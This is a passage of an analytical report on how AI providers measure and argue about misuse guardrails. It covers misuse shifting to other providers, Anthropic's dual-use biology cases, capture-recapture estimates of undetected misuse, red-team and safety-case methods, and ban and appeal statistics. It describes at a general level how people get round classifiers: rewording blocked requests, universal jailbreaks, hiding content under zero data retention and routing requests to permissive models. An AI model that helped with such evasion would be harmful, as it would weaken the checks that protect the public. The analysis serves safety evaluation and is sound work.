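Blocking can also push misuse to another provider. Suppose the company's assistant usually receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, and the people who send 300 of them get tired of being blocked and switch to a competitor. The competitor's guardrail catches half of what they send.

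| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to the company | 1,000 | 700 |
| Correct blocks by the company | 900 | 630 |
| The company's misses | 100 | 70 |
| The competitor's misses of these users' requests | 0 | 150 |
| **Total misses** | 100 | 220 |

The company's prevalence and misses both fall by about 30%, and even a perfect audit would show the same drop, but misses across the two services combined more than double. If those users had given up instead, the company's figures would be the same and the improvement would be real. Without information from outside its own service, the company can't tell whether they did.

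Some misuse continues where no provider can monitor or block it. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work on Claude. But the platform runs on the agency's own computers with a local model, so its continued use will not appear in Anthropic's logs.

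### The five biological cases

Anthropic also describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons but could also serve medicine or public health.

| Subject | Blocked | Allowed | Where the work moved | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | All exchanges linked to a grant application | Later editing of research documents | Models from other providers | A block, followed by an investigation |
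| Bird flu | Such work on stronger models, according to Anthropic | Thousands of messages on weaker models | Two of Anthropic's weakest models | Not stated |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Nothing reported | Drafting of a full grant application | No move reported | Not stated, though logins linked the account to a banned network |
| Venoms | Little, by design | Most of the work | No move reported | Not stated |
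| Toxins | Little, by design | Most of the work | No move reported | Not stated |

In the mosquito-borne virus case, the block was more useful as a lead than as an entry in a monthly total. The classifier blocked the requests in May 2026, which would look like a simple success in a log. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the application named a military research institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its services. The platform used zero data retention to hide the scientists' content, but its developers described the scientists as customers when they used Claude outside that arrangement.

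The platform was already sending a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later redirected biology requests to more permissive models. A redirected request never reaches Anthropic, so the company's log contains neither a block nor a miss for it. This change could have caused a fall in biology blocks after May even if the researchers were asking for as much help as before. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

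In the bird flu case, the researcher used Anthropic's weaker models, which provided mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. Anthropic believes its classifiers forced the researcher to use them. If so, a count of blocks would leave out this effect, because people deterred from using a model send it no requests to block. But Anthropic reports no blocked attempts by this researcher on its stronger models, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for another reason, such as price.

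A customer of the account shared by more than a dozen people used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft the smallpox-related application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the project was dual-use and focused on weakening a virus. The venom and toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from information about known biological weapons, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

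These cases should not automatically count as guardrail misses, since reviewers might well decide that research into a painkiller doesn't violate the written policy. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A table of bans by reason would therefore list these bans as location violations and might not mention biology.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard for this kind of science, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company favours giving access to verified researchers and retaining enough data to detect misuse.

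### Uncertain intent and the 30-day sweep

Anthropic says that the people in the five cases are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the mosquito-borne virus research was meant for weapons, though he found the military connection concerning. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His concern may be justified, but the cases are evidence of potentially dangerous research rather than a weapons plot.

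Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* overstates the finding by describing the 35 as efforts with "potentially concerning activity".

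The search selected activity by institution rather than by the guardrail's decisions, so it could find research that no classifier had flagged. It would probably have missed users who hid their affiliation. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how many of the 35 efforts had dual-use potential, so readers can't calculate a rate of dangerous research from the result.

### Tips, victims and public research

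Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Its investigations of two of the nine influence operations in the 2026 report began with outside tips. One tip, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, concerned propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of that content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a guardrail had little to detect in the text.

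The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform, and it led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. It is unclear whether the person moved to Claude after a ban or used both services all along, and neither company could have found out from its own logs. Sharing tips is one of the few ways providers can detect misuse that moves from one service to another.

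Public research can help an operator decide what to look for. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T. More than three years later, Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T. The account's activity closely matched the description. Public research can also show what happened after content left the service. Anthropic can watch people prepare an influence campaign, but it relies on outside sources to measure how many people the campaign reached.

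Victims can report harm that a provider never sees, but they often don't know that AI was involved or which company supplied it. The 25,000 dating-app users had little reason to complain to Anthropic, because the studio had told them they were talking to people. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic was the one that notified affected organisations. A victim's report helps a provider most when it includes something traceable, such as the text of a message or the time of an attack.

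Incident databases collect published accounts of harm involving AI, so they share the bias towards newsworthy cases that Marchal and colleagues found in press reports. An operator can still use one to test its guardrail by checking whether an incident involved its service and, if so, whether the guardrail flagged anything at the time.

### Estimating unseen cases from overlap

If two sources find cases independently, the overlap between them can provide an estimate of how many cases neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which n₁₂ have tags. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should be close to the tagged share of the whole population, N:

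n₁₂ ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ n₁₂

Suppose that over a year the company confirms 60 cases of misuse through its classifiers and 40 through tips, with 12 found by both. A case is a whole operation, however many requests it involved. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200. The company has found 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 112 undetected.

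Treating the tips as a test of the classifiers gives the same answer. The classifiers found 12 of the 40 cases in the tips, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all cases, their 60 cases imply a total of 200. This 30% is compatible with the guardrail's 90% recall on harmful requests, because some cases consist entirely of requests that look harmless on their own.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 267 with 9 shared cases and 160 with 15.

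Researchers have used capture-recapture to study people who avoid being counted. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites studies of opiate users in Barcelona and Dublin and of criminals in the marijuana industry. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version with two inspectors, which could also help with audits. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same requests, and one finds 20 violations and the other 18, with 12 in common. Together they found 26, and the estimated total is 30, so they probably missed about 4.

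Both versions assume that the two sources are independent. The table shows how the company's estimate changes if they are not, with the classifiers still finding 60 cases and the tips still revealing 40.

| Situation | Shared cases | Estimated total | True total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 12 | 200 | 200 | 112 | 112 |
| Partners search for cases the company has told them about | 24 | 100 | 200 | 24 | 124 |
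| Partners report only what they expect the classifiers to miss | 4 | 600 | 200 | 504 | 104 |
| Another 300 cases are invisible to both sources | 12 | 200 | 500 | 112 | 412 |

Linked sources can therefore push the estimate in either direction. AI companies' sources are often linked. Anthropic, for example, shares intelligence with industry partners. Banning an account as soon as a tip arrives can also reduce the overlap between sources, because the company's classifiers can no longer find the case later. The company can partly correct for this by checking whether the classifiers had flagged the account before the tip.

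Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they always make the estimate too low. The 300 extra cases in the last row might involve customers with zero data retention and harm that no outsider has noticed. Neither source could find them, so they don't affect the overlap. A third source would help only if it could detect some of those cases, as a bank might detect fraud that neither the classifiers nor the company's partners can. The two reviewers have the same weakness, since a violation too subtle for one is probably difficult for the other.

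A limited search of research preprints found no study that applies capture–recapture to AI misuse, although one may exist. The nine influence operations Anthropic described can't provide an estimate either, because the company explains how it found each one but doesn't say which ones a second source found independently.

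## Building an assurance argument from log evidence

No combination of classifiers, audits and tips finds every case of misuse, so an operator has to argue from incomplete evidence that its service is safe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer, which has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low for an AI assistant that could otherwise help people cause large-scale harm. The example contains no data from a real service, but it sets out the estimates the argument needs, so readers can check which of them a guardrail log could supply.

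### The claim and the threat

The developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars a year. Threat experts then narrow the problem to novices pursuing one route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. Clymer and colleagues define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on the project.

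The developer must also show that the assistant can't raise the risk above the limit in any other way. An espionage group like GTG-1002 falls outside the definition of a novice, so the developer would need a separate argument about such groups.

The hypothetical developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs input and output classifiers that log what they block. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

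### Effort as a measure of safeguards

Clymer and colleagues measure these safeguards by how long it takes someone to defeat them. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of a real attack, and the developer withholds it from the team that builds the safeguards. A red team then tries to get useful answers to the requests. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

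Bans would interrupt this test, so red teamers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever they would have been banned. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Red teamers may also choose the easiest requests first, which real attackers can't do because they need particular answers at particular stages. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, an error in the cautious direction.

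A guardrail with high recall can still take little effort to bypass. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 90%, and each rewording of a blocked request has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through. A persistent user would need ten attempts on average, or about ten minutes at one a minute. The effort required can also fall suddenly if someone publishes a way to bypass the guardrail. Anthropic's paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours in total and found one broadly effective method, but anyone who read about such a method online could use it in minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

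A failed search for weaknesses is evidence of safety only if the searchers were good at finding them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff worked on the example, therefore wants separate arguments that red teams are capable and well-incentivised. The example's fictional developer pays its contractors a bonus for success, drops the weakest performers and excludes people who own shares in the company. A guardrail log also records attempts to get past the safeguards, but nobody knows how skilled or motivated the people making them were. If they were unskilled and not trying hard, even ten thousand failed attempts are weak evidence that a patient expert would fail.

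### From effort to risk

The next step is to estimate whether the extra effort would stop enough attempts from succeeding. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that exists without it:

added risk = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time people invest. The chance of success after time t is p_none(t) without the assistant and p_post(t) with the protected assistant. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant prints a different curve, but its definitions imply p_none.)

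Nobody can measure p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, by adding the time lost to safeguards:

p_post(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r ÷ Q)

A novice using the assistant without safeguards makes Q useful requests per day, so r requests take r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer, where E(r) comes from the red team's curves.

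Suppose the company with the million-request assistant applies this to malware that could disable hospital computers. Its experts expect 10 attempts a year, each lasting 100 days, and $100 million in damage from each success. Without the assistant, 1% of attempts would succeed. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success would rise steadily to 5% by day 100. A novice would make two useful requests a day.

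| Time to evade safeguards, per request | Requests fulfilled in 100 days | Chance of success | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5% | $40 million |
| Half a day | 100 | 2.5% | $15 million |
| One day | 67 | 1.7% | $7 million |
| Two days | 40 | 1% | $0 |

In the second row, each request takes a full day instead of half a day. After 100 days, the novice has made as much progress as an unprotected user would make in 50, so the chance of success is 2.5%. The total risk is 10 × $100 million × 2.5%, or $25 million. Subtracting the $10 million of risk that would exist anyway leaves $15 million of added risk. Beyond two days per request, the formula gives a negative added risk because it assumes that people keep using the assistant no matter how much it slows them down.

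If the company's limit on added risk is $10 million, evading the safeguards must take at least three quarters of a day per request. Safeguards that took a red team one day per request to evade would pass. But if experts had underestimated the number of attempts by half, the added risk would be $13 million and the same safeguards would fail.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though they think developers can choose values that overstate the risk. However, a model that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies for no benefit.

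### Inputs that logs can and cannot update

| Input | Source in the example | What a guardrail log could add |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement | A minimum, from confirmed attempts |
| Time people invest | Expert judgement | How long confirmed attackers continued on this service |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Success without the assistant | Expert judgement | Nothing |
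| Success with an unprotected assistant | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Almost nothing, since the deployed assistant has safeguards |
| Useful requests per day | Experts and capability tests | Request rates of confirmed attackers, distorted by blocks |
| Time to evade safeguards | Red team | New evasion methods, and the time between bans |

Block counts are a poor substitute for the number of attempts. The company correctly blocked 900 requests in a month, but one script sent 700 of them, and the other 200 could include insults, scams and idle curiosity. To use the model, the company needs the number of people who would work on one particular attack for more than two weeks, which might be zero or five.

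Investigators can use logs to lower the estimate of how long it takes to get past a guardrail, but they can't safely use them to raise it. If they find a user who got past the guardrail in an hour, the red team's estimate of one day is too high, at least for people who know that method. Six months of blocked attempts don't show that evasion takes longer than a day, because successful evasions aren't logged as blocks.

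The inputs that can't be updated from logs may matter more than those that can. Suppose the company replaces its main model with a more capable one, which would raise a novice's chance of success without guardrails from 5% to 8%, while evading the guardrails still takes one day per request. The added risk rises from $7 million to $17 million, well over the limit, yet the guardrail log could look the same.

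### Three policies and a one-month response

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It continues the red-team evaluation for as long as the assistant is in use. If the developer predicts from the evaluation that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

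Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary. To check whether one month is short enough, they simulate deployments in which novices start attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak, which makes the model answer as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare.

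This result depends on the kind of harm. Many attempts in the simulation are still unfinished when the jailbreak appears, so the developer can intervene before they succeed. But someone who needs only a few answers could cause harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem and say their case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

The finished safety case rests on three main claims: no other route to harm matters, the policies keep the risk on this route below the threshold, and the safeguards stay in place. Expert judgement supports most of the details. The only evidence for timely responses is the developer's policy, and the same commitments are part of the evidence that safeguards will remain in place. As in the ICO's example, a written policy shows that the policy exists, not that it was followed. A log could supply some of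 the missing evidence by showing that the classifiers ran and how long staff took to respond.

### Six claims and their defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. The table gives defeaters for claims the company might make about its assistant.

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail ran on all traffic last month | A completed check for each of the million requests in the billing records | Steps that no check covers, such as tool calls | Supported for the steps that the log covers |
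| It blocks less than 1% of harmless requests | 5,895 blocks in a million requests | Much higher rates for some customers | Supported as an average |
| It now catches a known attack | Tests with new versions of the attack | Versions unlike those tested | Supported for similar versions |
| Staff act within two days of a serious alert | Times of alerts and restrictions | Misuse that raises no alert | Supported for detected cases |
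| Misuse is rare | Confirmed blocks and random audits of allowed traffic | Operations whose requests look harmless one at a time | Unsupported by blocks alone; partly supported with audits |
| The service causes little harm | Capability tests, red-team effort and reports from outside | A single serious miss | Unsupported by the log, which can only contradict it |

The billing records matter for the first claim because they count requests independently of the guardrail. If they list a million requests and the guardrail completed checks on 998,000, then 2,000 went unchecked. At the usual prevalence, about two of those would be harmful. The number could be much higher if an attacker had learned how to make the check fail.

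The company can check the limit on false alarms without reading any requests, because even if all 5,895 blocks were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.6%. The rate for a small group, such as research chemists, could still be much higher than this average.

To show that a new guardrail stops a known attack, the company can generate 300 random variations of the attack and test the guardrail on them. If it blocks all of them, then by the rule of three, its miss rate for such variations is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the fix works, but not that the guardrail performs well against other threats.

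Response times are easy to misread because they count from the alert, and a campaign like GTG-1002's may have been running for some time by then. A company could also cut its average response time from five days to one by raising fewer alerts about complicated cases. It should therefore publish the number of alerts too, and measure the time from the first harmful request wherever investigators can date that request.

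Most readers care most about the claims about misuse and harm, but a broader argument also needs the four claims above them. A strong red-team result is no use if the classifiers were switched off for a week, and a good simulation that assumes staff respond within a month is no use if they take three. Even when all four claims are well supported, though, they don't establish the claims about misuse or harm.

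### What a year without incidents is worth

An operator may argue more directly that its service is safe because it has run for a year without a known serious incident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examine this kind of argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they ask what someone can conclude after software has run for a time t₀ without failing.

They assume that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of no failure during a further time t is e^(−λt). Suppose an observer knows nothing about λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After the failure-free period, the probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives:

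chance of no failure during a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one quiet year, the chance that the next year will also be quiet is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The chance is 92% for the next month and 9% for the next ten years. An observer would need 99 quiet years to be 99% confident that the coming year will be quiet.

The formula gives the same answer whether an operator measures a year of service as 12 months or as 12 million requests, although the second sounds like far more experience. After 12 million requests without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 12 million will also pass without one.

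Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. Someone who already has good reasons to trust a system can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In their example, an observer has seen a program run for a thousand hours without failing and wants to be at least 50% confident that it will run for a million. The observer could reach that level by starting out 46% confident, in which case the thousand hours of testing added only four percentage points.

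Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They say cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible but has made other doubts more important, such as whether the method for recognising failures is trustworthy.

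That doubt is severe for AI misuse because a successful fraud is easier to overlook than a crashed program and may never be traced to the assistant that wrote the messages. Suppose the company learns of only one serious incident in ten. A year without known incidents then provides about as much evidence as five weeks of perfect observation. Under the same assumption of initial ignorance, the chance that the next year will be free of incidents, known or unknown, is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or 9% instead of 50%.

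### Users who learn

The formula is also valid only if the future resembles the past. Littlewood and Strigini warn that their predictions are a sophisticated form of extrapolation, and that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. An AI service's reliability can change even at a single site, because its users learn and begin to use it differently.

Ordinary software faults differ greatly in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. An engineer could reasonably ignore such a fault if users encountered it only by accident, but an attacker looks for it, can trigger it every day after finding it, and can tell others how to do the same. A weakness that caused no incidents last year may therefore cause hundreds next month,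 even though the software hasn't changed.

Even Clymer and colleagues' worst-case simulation assumes that releasing a universal jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts. In the hospital example, losing all protection raises the added risk to $40 million a year. If publicity about the jailbreak also doubled the number of attempts, the figure would be $80 million, and the company would have less time to react than predicted.

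Repairs create a further problem because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can make software less reliable by an unlimited amount, so confidence in the repaired version has to come partly from watching it run. Sangfor's guardrail had six updates in about two months, which gave each version roughly ten days in service. A claim that "the guardrail has run for two months without a serious failure" would combine the short records of several different versions. Testing each new version against old attacks justifies carrying over some of the earlier confidence, though how much is a matter of judgement.

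### Updating the case while the system runs

If users, models and guardrails all change, a safety case written before release will gradually become inaccurate. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by AISI staff and co-authors, describes a safety case as an ongoing process in which developers may have to keep revising their assumptions, threat models and safeguards. In this process, a red team or jailbreak bounty provides a continuous signal of risk, and the developer recalculates when the signal changes.

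Safety engineers traditionally write an assurance argument to get a system approved and don't expect to update it often (Denney, Menzies and Pai, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2023). On that view, having to change the argument after the system enters service suggests that it was invalid to begin with. Denney and colleagues, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, are extending safety cases to cover changes during operation, with indicators that measure safety performance.

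Their work builds on *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, in which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed safety cases that support continuous safety management. The main idea is to check whether the assumptions made during a system's design still hold while it runs. For the company, these assumptions might include a recall of at least 80%, an evasion time of at least three quarters of a day and no more than 10 attempts a year. Each assumption needs an indicator, a limit and a person responsible for acting when the indicator crosses that limit.

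One change can affect many parts of the argument, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect". If the company introduces a new fallback model for blocked requests, it has to test that model's capabilities, repeat the red-team evaluation, and reconsider whether a block still prevents harm. These consequences are easier to find if the safety case lists the evidence each claim depends on.

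*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. Such cases are also easier to build for robots than for guardrails, because sensors can continuously measure a robot's speed and the force it exerts. A guardrail's recall can't be measured this way, and the company's other assumptions depend on red teams and expert judgement. A dashboard that tracks only what is easy to count would miss changes in these assumptions, so it wouldn't keep the safety case up to date.

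A company can also use frequent revisions to avoid bad news. Suppose the audit puts recall at 70%, below the assumed minimum of 80%. The company could honestly revise the risk estimate, or it could lower the minimum to 65% and say the argument still holds. Keeping every version of the argument, with the date and reason for each change, lets reviewers see which it did.

### Criticism from safety engineers

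Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who warned about "paper safety", also argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from established industries without adopting much of the method. In their view, AI developers tend to finish a model, test it and call it safe because they found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they justify an engine's safety mainly through decisions made throughout its design.

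A conventional safety case would begin long before the system produces any logs. The developer would list the hazards, remove those it can and reduce the rest, for example by changing the training data before adding guardrails. It would then document the residual risk and name someone with the authority to accept it. The UK Ministry of Defence already expects its teams to maintain safety cases throughout a system's life (*Safety Cases*, 2023).

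Feakins and colleagues also recommend hazard logs, which list the ways a system could cause harm and track what the organisation is doing about each one. A guardrail log instead lists decisions about individual requests. The company's guardrail log might contain 900 correct blocks but no entry for the risk that its classifier can't recognise missile software, which would be an important entry in a hazard log.

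The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example. Feakins and colleagues direct it mainly at earlier work, including a 2024 framework whose lead author was Clymer. In the 2025 example, the developer continues the red-team evaluation throughout deployment and commits to acting on the results. Clymer and colleagues also expect developers to keep reducing risk where they can, even when it is already below the threshold. This is close to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues recommend. But the example still starts with a finished, dangerous model and doesn't address whether the developer should have trained it differently.

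The safety engineers' own literature contains a stronger reply. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system, and complained that there was little hard evidence about how much the recommended practices help. Neither tests nor a careful development history can replace the other. An operator that buys its model from another company may have no development history to present.

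AI researchers also disagree about how useful safety cases are. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that they can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but acknowledge open questions about method. Feakins and colleagues report that another researcher, Greenblatt, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which surveyed researchers working on safety cases, found disagreement about whether safety cases will make frontier systems much safer.

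The criticism leads to a practical test for guardrail evidence, which is whether any log results would make the company change how it releases or runs its service. If none would, citing the logs in a safety case is paper safety.

### Signals that trigger a review

A signal can justify action without proving that anything is wrong. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had crossed an alert threshold for cyber capability but hadn't reached the higher level at which Google's framework calls for stronger protection. Google responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. That signal came from capability tests, but an operator can set alert thresholds for its logs in the same way.

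How strong a signal has to be depends on the costs of acting and of waiting. Temporary restriction is worthwhile if:

chance that the signal is right × harm avoided > cost of the restriction

Suppose the company can stop new accounts from running commands for a week, which would lose it $50,000 in business. If attackers had found a way past the guardrail, the restriction would prevent $1 million in expected damage. The company should therefore act on any signal with more than a 5% chance of being right. A type of alert that had been correct only 15% of the time would justify the restriction, even though it would be a very poor measure of misuse.

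The company could write down a list of triggers before it needs them:

| Signal | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail fails to check some requests | One hour | Hold unchecked requests until the check works |
| A tester or user demonstrates a universal jailbreak | One day | Restrict the affected tools and start a repair |
| The live guardrail's blocks fall 5% below those of the frozen classifier | One week | Read the requests on which they disagree |
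| The monthly audit of 30,000 allowed requests finds eight or more misses | One week | Repeat the red-team evaluation and recalculate the risk |

The limit of eight misses balances the risk of false alarms against the risk of overlooking a decline in recall. When recall is 90%, the audit finds three misses a month on average, and chance alone would produce eight or more about once in seven years. If recall fell to 50%, the average would be 15, and the audit would find eight or more in about 98% of months. A limit of five would catch smaller declines but cause a false alarm more than twice a year.

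The audit may still be too slow for the threat in Clymer and colleagues' example. Suppose someone releases a universal jailbreak on the first day of a month. The company collects its sample over 30 days, and four full-time reviewers take about 22 more days to spend 500 hours reading it. If the company then takes a month to respond, the total is 82 days, just within the three months the simulation allowed. If the jailbreak appeared late in the month, the first sample might contain too few cases to raise the alarm, and the company would miss the deadline. Weekly samples or faster signals, such as the jailbreak bounty, would shorten the delay.

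Lifting a restriction should require stronger evidence than imposing one. Once new accounts can't run commands, the guardrail will block fewer dangerous commands because fewer people can attempt them, so that drop is no reason to restore access. The company could instead wait until its red team, attacking the repaired guardrail in a test environment with the tools switched back on, again needs at least three quarters of a day to get each request past it.

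## Who can check the logs and the claims made from them

The company's triggers for a review depend on its own counts, reviewers and record of which classifier was running. Outsiders who must decide whether to believe its safety case need a way to check these, but most can see very little.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retained text, scores, accounts and versions | Text under zero data retention; what users do elsewhere |
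| Business customer | Its own requests and the results the provider returns | Other customers' traffic; the provider's classifier versions |
| Auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Whatever its contract excludes |
| Regulator | Records it can legally demand | Records that nobody kept |
| Public | Published totals, selected cases and its own tests | Total traffic; samples of allowed requests |

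A business customer can audit its own traffic even under zero data retention, because it can keep the text that the provider deletes. But if it sends 10,000 of the million monthly requests, its traffic would contain only about one of the guardrail's 100 misses, so it would learn little about the guardrail's recall even if it read everything.

The public can test a service from outside. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A small test like this can show that a reporting channel is broken, but it can't measure how often the guardrail fails.

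For most other claims, the public has to trust the developer. The National quotes a social media user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Researchers also have important gaps in their evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because rapid development makes systematic data hard to collect, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

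### Published bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, gives totals for the first half of 2026. The table compares these with totals for the second half of 2025, from the January edition of the same publication, and for the second half of 2024, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
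|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Readers can't tell which from the totals.

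They can't provide a false-positive rate either. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some wrongly banned users will have opened another account or left instead of appealing.

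The total number of accounts is the most obvious missing figure, and without it nobody can calculate what share of users Anthropic banned. Anthropic also doesn't break down the bans by reason, and its grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location. The 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse came from a year in which it banned at least 1.45 million accounts, so the total number of bans is a poor guide to serious misuse.

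OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. For the first half of 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. That is about eight times the 15,079 Anthropic made in the same period. Neither company divides its count by users, conversations or uploaded images, so readers can't tell from these counts which service has more abuse or which detects it better. Anthropic's three subtotals add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 of its reports unexplained.

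OpenAI and Anthropic publish further counts in standard spreadsheets under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that is separate from the AI Act. The European Commission says the common format lets people compare services and check the reports against a second database. Comparing AI companies is still difficult. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that one violating item can produce several recorded actions, and that it files warnings under suspensions of service. Treating all those entries as bans would overstate the number of bans. OpenAI's report covers all of 2025, whereas Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) starts in May and covers only some features of Claude's website.

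OpenAI's response times can also be misleading, because it calculates the median for a broad category from the medians of its subcategories, without weighting them by volume. If 1,000 reports in one subcategory had a median of 1 hour and 10 in another had a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours. OpenAI publishes one denominator, but it is only the number of monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

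A table of successful appeals might also leave out any accounts restored outside the appeals process, even if the provider restored thousands at once. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, refers to a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026 and a broader fix that followed.

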